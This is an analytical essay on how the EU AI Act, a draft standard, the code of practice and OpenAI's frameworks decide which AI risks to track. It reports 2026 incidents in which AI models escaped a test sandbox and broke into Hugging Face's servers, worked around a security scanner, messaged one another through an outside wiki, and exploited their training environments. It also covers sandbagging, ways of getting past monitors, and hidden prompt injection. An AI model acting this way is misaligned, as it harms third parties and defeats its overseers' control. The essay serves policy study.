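One part of the act covers "high-risk" systems, which are AI products used for sensitive tasks such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or helping to run a power grid. Their makers must deal with risks that are "reasonably foreseeable". The other part covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which lawmakers thought could pose "systemic risk" across the EU. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models who sign a voluntary code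 of practice must assess four dangers, however unlikely they think those dangers are.

### From "foreseeable" to "reasonably foreseeable"

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Article 9 of its draft required the makers of high-risk systems to identify "known and foreseeable" risks. In 2022 the national governments suggested covering only the risks most likely to occur, which would have put a likelihood test into the law. The European Parliament preferred "reasonably foreseeable", and the final act uses that wording.

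The final text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, also limits which risks a company must address. The company must identify risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that arise when people use the system for its intended purpose, and evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The article covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. Read literally, that excludes a severe danger if nobody knows how to reduce it in these ways.

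Software that ranks job applications may mark down people with gaps in their careers, many of whom have been ill or raised children. This is a known risk. Applicants may also hide instructions to the AI in white text on a white page, which is reasonably foreseeable misuse. The language model inside the software might also pursue some aim of its own by deceiving the people who rely on it. The company selling the software has probably read about that possibility, but few regulators would expect a maker of recruitment software to investigate it.

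The best argument for adding "reasonably" is that "foreseeable" alone has almost no limit, since most accidents look predictable afterwards. Japanese judges who read the same earthquake forecast disagreed about whether the tsunami at Fukushima was foreseeable. Without that word, an AI company would face the same uncertainty with every product.

A very strict rule can also make companies less honest. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) gives the example of medical devices, whose makers had to reduce risks "as far as possible". In 2010 the Commission objected to a standard that let manufacturers weigh the costs, and the European edition of the standard then ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised their clients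 to go on weighing costs but to keep the analysis in a separate document. That dispute was about how far to reduce risks, but a duty to identify every foreseeable risk could have a similar effect. Companies would still decide that some risks were too remote to pursue, and would be tempted to keep their reasons out of the file.

The argument against the narrower wording starts with the word "reasonable", which the act doesn't define. Some legal scholars borrow a definition from negligence law and economics, under which a company must keep looking for risks as long as the expected benefit of looking exceeds the cost. Suppose a test costs €50,000 and could reveal a defect that would otherwise do €20 million of harm. If the test has a 1% chance of finding such a defect, its expected benefit is €200,000 and the company should run it. At 0.1%, the expected benefit is €20,000 and the company may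 skip it. But the company has to estimate that chance before running the test. If it believes a risk is remote, it will conclude that it need not run the test that could have corrected that belief.

AI agents make risks even harder to foresee. A user gives an agent a goal, and the agent decides how to reach it, sometimes by using other AI systems. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study with funding from Microsoft, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that rules based on people's ability to foresee and control risks may become unworkable for such systems. They add that often only one firm in the supply chain knows about a risk, so the maker of the recruitment software may never learn what the developer of the underlying model found in its tests.

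If they are right, a company's duty could shrink as its product becomes less predictable, because the company could reasonably have foreseen fewer specific harms. A regulator could reply that anyone who sells an agent can foresee that it will sometimes do unexpected things, and can restrict its access to bank accounts or servers without guessing what those things will be.

Article 9 does require a company to deal with risks it missed at first. The company must manage risk throughout the product's life, review that process regularly, and evaluate any other risks that emerge from its monitoring after sale. Those risks are then known, so the company has to address them in the next round of risk management, even if nobody could have foreseen them at the start. The company must also judge both the risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk.

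But the monitoring data come largely from the product's own use, so a risk usually has to appear there before the company reconsiders it. Article 9 does not specify any outside event, such as a competitor's new model or a published experiment, that obliges a company to reassess a danger it once considered far-fetched.

### A draft standard without acceptable levels

Companies will get most of the practical detail from prEN 18228, a standard that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting. If the EU cites the finished version in its Official Journal, regulators will presume that companies following the standard meet the requirements it covers.

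CEN and CENELEC's May 2026 draft, *AI Risk Management*, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It requires companies to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The draft takes its definition of acceptable risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, but it leaves each company to turn society's values into specific limits, a task for which Guide 51 relies on a committee.

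The draft also tells companies to take into account the "state of the art". A note describes this as generally accepted good practice, not necessarily including "the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage". That is sensible for most of these companies. A small firm that makes exam-grading software can't rebuild its product every time a new paper appears, and many experimental methods turn out not to work.

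The definition is less sensible for spotting new dangers, because the first evidence of a new AI hazard is nearly always experimental. When the UK AI Security Institute first tested models for self-replication, there was no accepted practice for such tests. The definition covers technical capability in products, processes and services, so a company could cite it as a reason not to use a paper's test, but could not fairly cite it as a reason to ignore a hazard the paper had revealed.

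Anyone can read the draft's table of contents, introduction, scope and many of its definitions online. Readers have to buy the 71-page document to see the requirements, which are in clauses 4 to 12. The German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), costs at least €173.40. DIN took public comments on it from 11 September to 11 November 2026.

The free table of contents lists a review of risk management in clause 11 and activities before and after sale in clause 12, under the headings "Information collection", "Information review" and "Actions to take". This structure closely follows ISO 14971, the medical device standard, under which a manufacturer reviews the information it collects for hazards it had not recognised and for risks that are no longer acceptable. If the AI standard's content also matches, it will give companies a firmer duty to reopen old judgements than Article 9 does.

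The draft standard was due out for comment by 12 February 2025 under the official timetable, but it went out on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months late. CEN and CENELEC now plan to publish the standard on 30 March 2027.

That delay has also held up the law. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because companies had no standards to follow. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems sold on their own and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products.

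In December 2026, no company has to comply with Article 9 yet. If the standard comes out on time, companies will have about eight months to put it into practice before the first deadline. If it is delayed by another 15 months, it will arrive in mid-2028, after the rules for stand-alone systems have started to apply.

### Four risks that a developer cannot leave out

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is one way to comply with them. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025), independent experts appointed by the Commission, wrote its longest chapter, Safety and Security, which covers severe risks and is for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces a statement by the drafters that gives OpenAI's o3 as an example of such a model.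 Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the law. OpenAI has since written a framework to meet the code.

Every signatory must assess four risks for every model that the chapter covers:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model makes it easier for someone to cause an attack or an accident with such weapons or materials.
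- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

A company has to find any other systemic risk itself. It starts by listing risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code gives examples, including major accidents, harm to public mental health, discrimination and the concentration of power. The company then decides which of the listed risks are systemic. Under the act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The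 company also considers whether the harm could happen quickly, set off other harms or be hard to reverse.

In both cases the company writes its scenarios after it has identified the risk, whereas the realistic-scenario test requires the scenario to come first. For the four fixed risks, a developer has to write a scenario itself and can't wait for a critic to come up with a convincing one.

The code's preamble also invokes the precautionary principle where the data don't yet allow a complete assessment, and says companies should extrapolate current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. The fact that no model can cause a particular harm today is therefore a weak reason for leaving that risk out.

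### Self-replication under the code

Suppose a developer has signed the code and is about to release a model with the abilities of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. The developer has to cover self-replication, because the code names it as a source of loss of control.

The company first writes scenarios. The code lets it decide how many to write and how detailed to make them, provided both are appropriate. In one scenario the model might copy its own weights out of a data centre, and in another a criminal might release a small model that spreads between household devices.

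Next, the developer gathers evidence by reading the research, looking at forecasts and past incidents, and testing the model. The tests must be at least "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. A frontier developer therefore has to use the best test there is, and must also do open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody thought to test for. In prEN 18228, "state of the art" means roughly the opposite, so a maker of exam-grading software may wait until other companies have adopted a test.

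The developer then models the risk by setting out the steps that lead to harm. This would have been very informative in November 2025, because in the experiment by Air and colleagues, only one step, getting the copy to run, still kept Opus 4.5 from succeeding regularly.

The developer then estimates probability and severity, which it may express in numbers or words. The code gives "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high" as an acceptable example. Such a rating is as hard to check as any other cell in a risk matrix.

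To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the developer defines tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. At least one tier must be higher than anything the model has reached. The code gives no numbers, so here are some invented ones for how often a model completes the whole chain:

| Tier | Test result | Safeguards (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of attempts against a poorly defended server | Watch for large outgoing transfers |
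| 2 | 50% of attempts against a poorly defended server | Run the model only on isolated machines until stronger monitoring is in place |
| 3 | 10% of attempts against a well-defended network | Do not release |

Opus 4.5 completed the chain in 16% of its runs, so the model is in tier 1. The developer must also add a safety margin for later improvements in capability, for tests that miss some of the model's abilities, and for people getting around safeguards. If the developer treats any result above 30% as tier 2, the model still passes.

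The developer's published rules must include an estimate of when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached. In November 2025, it would have had two results on which to base that estimate, 6% in May and 16% in November. From those results, linear growth would reach 50% after more than a year and a half, and steady exponential growth would reach it in six or seven months. The next model, Opus 4.6, came out three months later and scored 81%.

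Both forecasts and the safety margin would have failed. But the code does not rely on them alone, because a developer must repeat the full assessment before it puts a new model on the market. The developer would have learned about the 81% before release and could have gone ahead only after making the risk acceptable. A company that reviewed its backlog every November would have had the new model on sale for nine months before it checked. If the safeguards took as long to build as in the earlier example, the developer following the code would have faced a costly delay, so it had good reason to start building them early.

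Under the code, if a risk is acceptable today but the developer can reasonably foresee that it soon won't be, the developer must act before proceeding. This rule uses reasonable foreseeability to make a company act earlier, whereas Article 9 uses it to limit what a company has to consider.

A developer must then keep its conclusions up to date. Its report on each model has to list the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for safety would fail, and it must update the report if one occurs. These conditions are review triggers that the developer writes down in advance. Other triggers include a serious incident or near miss with a similar model, a material change in what the model can do, and a big improvement in testing methods. For its most capable models, the developer also updates the report at least every six months. It reassesses its framework as a whole at least once a year,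 looking 12 months ahead.

A developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed, if the developer will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on every identified systemic risk. The last exception could let risk build up slowly, because the developer may disregard minor increases in capability, which can add up to a large one. The drafters limited this problem by requiring any reference model newer than the code to have passed a full assessment of its own.

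### A software outage under the code

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers and grounded flights around the world. If many companies let the same AI model write code for critical systems, it could make the same mistake for all of them. The model's developer would first have to decide whether this risk is systemic, because it isn't one of the four fixed risks.

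The outage would clearly affect the EU market and spread at scale, and it would happen fast and set off other failures. But it is doubtful whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, as it must be to count as systemic. A developer could reasonably argue that weaker models also write faulty code, and more of it, so the risk isn't systemic. Another could reasonably answer that nobody trusts a weak model to write unchecked code for an airport.

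If the developer decides that the risk is systemic, it follows the same steps as for self-replication. But because this risk is not one of the fixed four, the developer can replace tiers with other criteria where tiers don't fit. Tiers fit badly here because better models usually write better code. The danger depends more on how much critical software people let the model write unchecked, so the developer might set its limit on that instead.

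| | Self-replication | Outage from faulty AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer assess it? | Always | Only if it judges the risk to be systemic |
| Scenarios, tests and estimate | Required | Required only after that judgement |
| Limit on acceptable risk | Measurable tiers | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers don't fit |
| If the developer thinks it far-fetched | It rates the risk as low and keeps testing | It can drop the risk |

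If the developer drops the risk, it doesn't write a scenario or set a limit for it. In its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, the developer must describe how it identified systemic risks. It must also be able to show the Office its key decisions on request. The code doesn't explicitly require the developer to list the risks it considered and rejected.

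The question comes up again with each new model, but a developer needn't repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, so it could carry the same answer forward for years. The AI Office can interrupt this by publishing a warning, because developers have to take information from the Office into account when they draw up their lists.

### The objection to the fixed list

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to download, objected in December 2024 that the first draft of the code gave remote dangers priority over more likely ones (*EU AI Act*, 2024). It called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model" and considered AI help with chemical or biological weapons a remote concern. It was much more worried about ordinary companies deploying immature AI at enormous scale, which could cause, for example, an outage like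 CrowdStrike's or errors in deciding who receives unemployment benefits.

Hugging Face also suspected that the list reflected the interests of the largest developers, whose own safety frameworks already focused on the same few dangers. It argued that small developers would struggle to comply, and that money spent on speculative harms could not be spent on harms for which there was already evidence. Hugging Face has its own interest here, since many small developers use its platform, but its point about resources also justifies deferring unlikely risks in general.

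The drafters accepted some of this. The first draft listed the automatic use of AI in research as a systemic risk. Hugging Face objected that it was at best a factor in other risks, and the final code treats it as one. But the drafters did not follow Hugging Face on large-scale discrimination, which was also on the first draft's list and which Hugging Face thought better grounded than most of the others. The final code includes it only as an example that companies draw on when they look for further risks.

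The final text responds to Hugging Face by leaving the list of risks open. Companies must consider many present harms, and the precautionary principle covers those that lack data. A stronger defence of the fixed list is that present harms get attention in other ways. Outages and wrongful benefit decisions produce victims, news reports and incident records, and the code requires companies to take such records into account. Loss of control might produce no incidents until a very serious one, so a process that relied on evidence of past harm would keep deferring it. The complaint about definitions is also much weaker now, because the code defines loss of control and researchers have since tested one route to it from beginning to end.

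Hugging Face has a stronger argument about the harms outside the list. The act's definition of systemic risk makes these harms harder to include, because a harm that older models can also cause may not be "specific" to the most advanced ones. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that "systemic risk" mostly stands in for uncertainty about what these models will do, and that the act leaves private companies to decide what the term covers. Carey also points to a gap between the act's two regimes. Harm often arises when someone builds a product on a model, but the product may escape close supervision unless its use is on the high-risk list. In the case of the AI-written update, for example, the model's developer can decide that the risk isn't systemic, and a general coding assistant isn't on the high-risk list.

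### Who can reopen the lists

The Commission must consider once a year whether to change the list of high-risk uses or the list of banned practices. It can add a high-risk use itself, but only within the eight areas the act already covers, such as employment and education. Banning another practice takes new legislation. Under *Article 112* of the act, as it stood before the Omnibus, the Commission need not report on adding new areas until 2 August 2028, and after that only every four years.

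To join the high-risk list, a use of AI must pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The European Commission stressed in its first annual review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), that the risk must be "demonstrable" and that novelty or public concern is not enough. This requirement protects companies from rules based on a passing scare, but it also makes it hard to list a use before it has hurt anyone, especially as the Commission drew part of its evidence from databases of past incidents.

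Most national governments that took part saw no need for changes, because the existing rules had hardly begun to apply. One government suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or spread malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other EU laws probably covered the danger, but it marked the subject for further monitoring. It gave no date in that passage for returning to the subject.

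Governments gave these views at meetings in May and June 2025, and the review came out on 20 May 2026. By then, self-replication had gone from rarely working in tests to usually working. An annual review is of little use if its evidence is a year old on publication. Lawmakers can move faster when they want to. Two months after the review, the Omnibus added new categories of banned AI, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

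Incidents can reopen a question much sooner. A company that follows the code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, and a death within ten. A model copying its own weights out of secure storage counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, companies report incidents involving high-risk systems to national authorities, which have seven days to take measures. All these deadlines start only after something has gone wrong.

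The code's list of four fixed risks has no expiry date. The act requires the AI Office to encourage reviews of the code "as appropriate", but sets no date for them. If a fifth risk became as serious as the other four next year, each company would have to identify it separately until someone revised the code.

The AI Office can also intervene by enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, which it has been able to do since 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus has expanded its role. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a danger that a company has dismissed. But the Office too needs evidence before it can require new safeguards against a systemic risk, because its evaluation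 must first have raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

Hill (2025) explains in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that enforcement starts a year later for models that were already on the market in August 2025 than for newer ones. The AI Office therefore has to wait until August 2027 to act on Claude Opus 4, but it can already act on Opus 4.6.

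## Which risks OpenAI and Google DeepMind track

The four dangers in the European code look much like those that AI companies had already listed for themselves. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its first list in December 2023. It revised the list in April 2025 and set several risks aside. During 2026, some of those risks appeared in its own models. Google DeepMind faced similar decisions and took the opposite view on one of them.

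OpenAI sets capability thresholds only for the risks it tracks. For each of these risks, it tests every major new model for the relevant ability and compares the results with the thresholds. If a model crosses one, OpenAI must have safeguards ready before release or, in the most serious cases, before developing the model further.

### The first list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI rated models from low to critical in each category. It would release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below, and would keep developing it only if that rating was high or below. OpenAI conceded that its definitions of these levels were speculative.

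Model autonomy was a broad category. A model would reach the critical level if it could survive and copy itself in the wild with minimal instruction, escape the company's security, or do AI research entirely on its own. A model would reach the critical level in persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, which OpenAI thought would make it "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

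OpenAI wrote that its four categories were almost certainly not exhaustive and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified.

### Five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced stricter rules for which risks the company tracks. A risk must now meet five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a similar framework from Meta.

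| Criterion | What OpenAI must be able to show | Example of a risk that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the AI capability to severe harm | A danger that nobody can describe step by step |
| Measurable | A test that closely follows the potential for that harm | A danger that researchers can describe but not test for |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A fraud that ruins a few hundred people |
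| Net new | Nobody could do this, at this scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Ordinary spam |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly prevent or repair afterwards | Slow damage that a government can still reverse |

None of the five criteria is about how likely the harm is. The first requires a realistic scenario, which is fairly easy to meet because the path to harm only has to be possible. OpenAI may therefore defer a risk it considers quite likely.

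The fifth criterion makes sense for a company that can change its product after release. If a harm builds up slowly, OpenAI has time to notice it and respond, but it has to prepare for a sudden attack in advance. This approach works only if someone watches for the slow harms and can tell when they are becoming hard to undo.

The "net new" criterion compares each model with the tools of 2021, so a long series of small increases in risk can't go unnoticed, as it could if the baseline rose with each new model. OpenAI weakened this protection elsewhere in the framework by allowing itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm the facts, announce the change and conclude that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and its safeguards would have to stay stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported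 that the revision divided safety experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

With the new criteria, the list changed as follows:

| Risk | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked under model autonomy | Tracked separately |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Tracked under model autonomy | Research Category |
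| Long-range autonomy | Tracked under model autonomy | Research Category |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked with other weapons | Research Category |
| Sandbagging | No category of its own | Research Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Tests for deception, under persuasion | Research Category |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Removed |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than in real use. A model undermines safeguards if, for example, it deceives its overseers or plants weaknesses in safety software.

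OpenAI calls a risk a "Research Category" if it could contribute to severe harm but doesn't meet all five criteria. The company promises to work out the scenarios in more detail, develop tests and publish summaries where it can. It also reviews each category "periodically" and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that can recommend changes. OpenAI gave no date for these reviews and named no event that would trigger one, so a Research Category is somewhere between a deferred risk and a watched one.

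### Why each risk missed the list

OpenAI didn't go through the criteria for each risk it left out, so readers have to infer some of the third column below from the reasons it gave.

| Risk | OpenAI's reason | Criterion it probably failed | What OpenAI may do as the capability develops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | Scenarios not mature enough | Plausible or measurable | Make it a tracked category |
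| Long-range autonomy | Scenarios not mature enough | Plausible or measurable | Set rules for internal and external use "as this category matures" |
| Nuclear and radiological | Key knowledge is classified, and materials are hard to get | Measurable | Strengthen safeguards, in consultation with the US government |
| Sandbagging | None specific to it | Unclear | Use better tests, or assume a cautiously high score |
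| Undermining safeguards | None specific to it | Unclear | Require safeguards that still work against such a model |
| Persuasion | Falls outside the definition of severe harm | Severe | Nothing under this framework |

OpenAI gave two general reasons for not tracking the Research Categories. Some need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and others cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards fit the second description well, because a model that hides its hacking ability harms nobody until someone uses that ability.

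Autonomous replication is the only research category for which OpenAI's planned response is to move it to the tracked list, and OpenAI did not specify a test result that would lead to the move. The category also covers less than its name suggests, because OpenAI counts replication here only if a model manages it without using abilities that belong to a tracked category. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, the models copied themselves by breaking into servers, so OpenAI could treat much of that evidence as cybersecurity evidence. This avoids counting the same ability twice, but a model could become very good at copying itself while autonomous replication stayed on the research list.

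OpenAI's decision to defer nuclear risks seems sound. Someone trying to build a bomb needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which a better chatbot can't supply, and OpenAI can't study weapon design properly outside a classified setting. The company also continued to train its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. New models come out every few months, and one could easily make an autonomy scenario more concrete, but they do little to change the main obstacle to building a bomb, which is getting the material and equipment.

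OpenAI wrote that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions from society as a whole, and that its own rules against political campaigning and manipulation, together with investigations of misuse, would deal with the rest. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives influence operations as an example of what those investigations cover. Developers can learn little about a propaganda campaign from a test before release, because the campaign's success depends on who runs it and how many people see it.

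The claim that persuasion can't cause severe harm is harder to accept. Sixteen months earlier, OpenAI had described a model rated critical for persuasion as a weapon for controlling nation-states. In 2025 it did not explain why such control no longer counted as severe harm. Its new definition covers only deaths, injuries and financial losses, so the collapse of a democracy would count only through any of these that it caused. The survey by Saeri and colleagues counted such a collapse as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

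The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key areas of risk. He thought the company was treating persuasion as an ordinary, reversible problem, and he did not expect it to remain one. He also regretted that OpenAI had dropped its commitment to search for unknown unknowns. The company could still revise the framework once a new danger became known, but the search was meant to find such dangers earlier.

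### When a risk is hard to measure

Suppose two risks are equally likely and severe, but researchers have a good test for only one of them. OpenAI would track that one and defer the other, even though it understands the other less well. If the deferred risk grew, OpenAI would not see the increase in its test scores.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. A threshold is not much use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it, and a company that adds vague categories to its list may only appear to be managing them. In 2023 OpenAI tracked model autonomy and persuasion with levels it called speculative. Moving a risk to a research programme could produce a proper test sooner than leaving it in a scorecard with a doubtful rating.

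This defence works less well for sandbagging, because every other category depends on accurate test results. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50% on a hacking test. A model that could score 70% holds back and scores 40%, so OpenAI concludes that it doesn't need the stronger safeguards. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by assuming a higher score than the one it observed, but it has to suspect the model first, and a model that sandbags well gives its testers little reason to.

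A similar problem affects misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, judged in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new version was clearly better than the old one but "totally inadequate" on misalignment. It welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the 2023 version had hardly mentioned. But it observed that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment, so OpenAI could omit them for a model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving people.

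OpenAI could have kept the hard-to-measure risks on the list with provisional levels and judged them by their possible consequences, as the medical device standard requires when nobody can estimate a probability. A year later, it did something similar in a separate document.

### Loss of control returns in May 2026

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with the EU's code and a Californian law on frontier AI. The framework covers the code's four fixed risks, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. It therefore brought back persuasion and several of the deferred autonomy risks under other names.

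OpenAI also used a much lower bar for severity in this framework, which covers foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

For loss of control, OpenAI wrote three tiers:

| Tier | What the model can do | How well it can hide |
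|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks, but less well than an expert | Deceives people only in narrow situations, with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Does long, complex work about as well as an expert | Reliably evades several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control |

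The monitoring in the table relies on a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. Another model can read this text and flag plans to deceive someone.

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially. It wrote no tiers for harmful manipulation because it is still developing a way to assess that risk and thinks monitoring after release will usually work better than testing beforehand. The May framework therefore listed both risks without setting firm thresholds for either.

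The new document improves on the old one in one important way. As the code requires, OpenAI now records the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. In 2025 it had promised only "periodic" reviews.

The evidence points mostly to the law, rather than maturing science, as the reason for the change. OpenAI presented the document as an account of how it meets legal requirements, and the document lists the same risks as the code. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Even so, the tiers show that OpenAI could write provisional levels for a risk before it could measure that risk well.

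### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills and, according to its first account, had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one it had not released.

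The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* calls this the most serious documented loss of control over an AI system.

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw in late May that models were reaching the open internet from their test environment, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. The first warning came at about the time OpenAI published its loss-of-control tiers. The company's technical report also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

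No monitor was watching the model that escaped. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes this to an underestimate of what the model could do, citing the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, as an organisation with limited resources should, but it had based those priorities on that underestimate.

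The incident is strong evidence that long-range autonomy had become a practical concern by mid-2026. OpenAI had defined that category as the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. In 2025 it wrote that a model with this ability might get around the company's test environments and monitoring, and so compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. That warning was not a detailed scenario with a test, but it shows that OpenAI knew the outline of the danger when it called the scenarios immature.

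It is much less clear that the deferral caused the break-in. OpenAI already tracked cybersecurity and had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in that category, the lower of its two thresholds. The failures were in containment, monitoring and the response to warnings, and a company can make those mistakes with any risk it tracks. If OpenAI had made long-range autonomy a tracked category in 2025, someone might have required monitoring for every test with tools.

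The harm also fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe. And the models were carrying out attacks because people had asked them to, though nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. The incident therefore shows more about what such models can do, and how recklessly they may pursue a task, than about whether they would try to escape if they had no task.

Other incidents during the year had more to do with unprompted behaviour. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site to leave messages for one another, and that the company did not disclose this for weeks. None of the five Research Categories mentions agents that communicate through outside websites. The 2023 search for unknown unknowns was meant to catch surprises of this kind, although nobody knows whether it would have caught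 this one.

In another case, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model designed for long tasks. The model had worked around a security scanner and described doing so in its reasoning. Each step looked acceptable, but no one would have approved the result. OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring to examine whole sequences of actions. The case is direct evidence of two deferred risks, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, and OpenAI responded to both without first adding either to its list of tracked risks.

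Anthropic and Google had problems similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic's Claude carried out four break-ins. Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies.

### How a tracked risk triggered action

OpenAI's treatment of its next model, Astra, shows how tracking a risk can make a difference. In early August, new test results suggested that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI defines Critical, its higher threshold for cybersecurity, in roughly these terms.

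According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the results came in over a few days. The company concluded one evening that it could not rule out the Critical level, and announced this the next day. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent. OpenAI acted without proof of the danger because, under its rules, being unable to rule it out was enough.

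By contrast, about two months passed between when models were first seen on the open internet and the July break-in. This comparison makes tracking a risk look slightly more effective than it was, because by August the company had just been through an embarrassing incident and would have been on alert anyway. But the staff who saw Astra's scores had a written threshold to compare them with, while the team that saw the escapes in May apparently had nothing equivalent.

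On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If monitors detect a probable violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

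OpenAI also wrote that it needed "a broader approach" that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". This is the closest the company has come to saying that the 2025 framework was too narrow, though it did not say that deferring any particular risk had been a mistake. One reason for a broader approach is that the framework focuses on what a model can do once released, while the summer's problems arose during training and testing.

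### A shelved model and poor work on safety research

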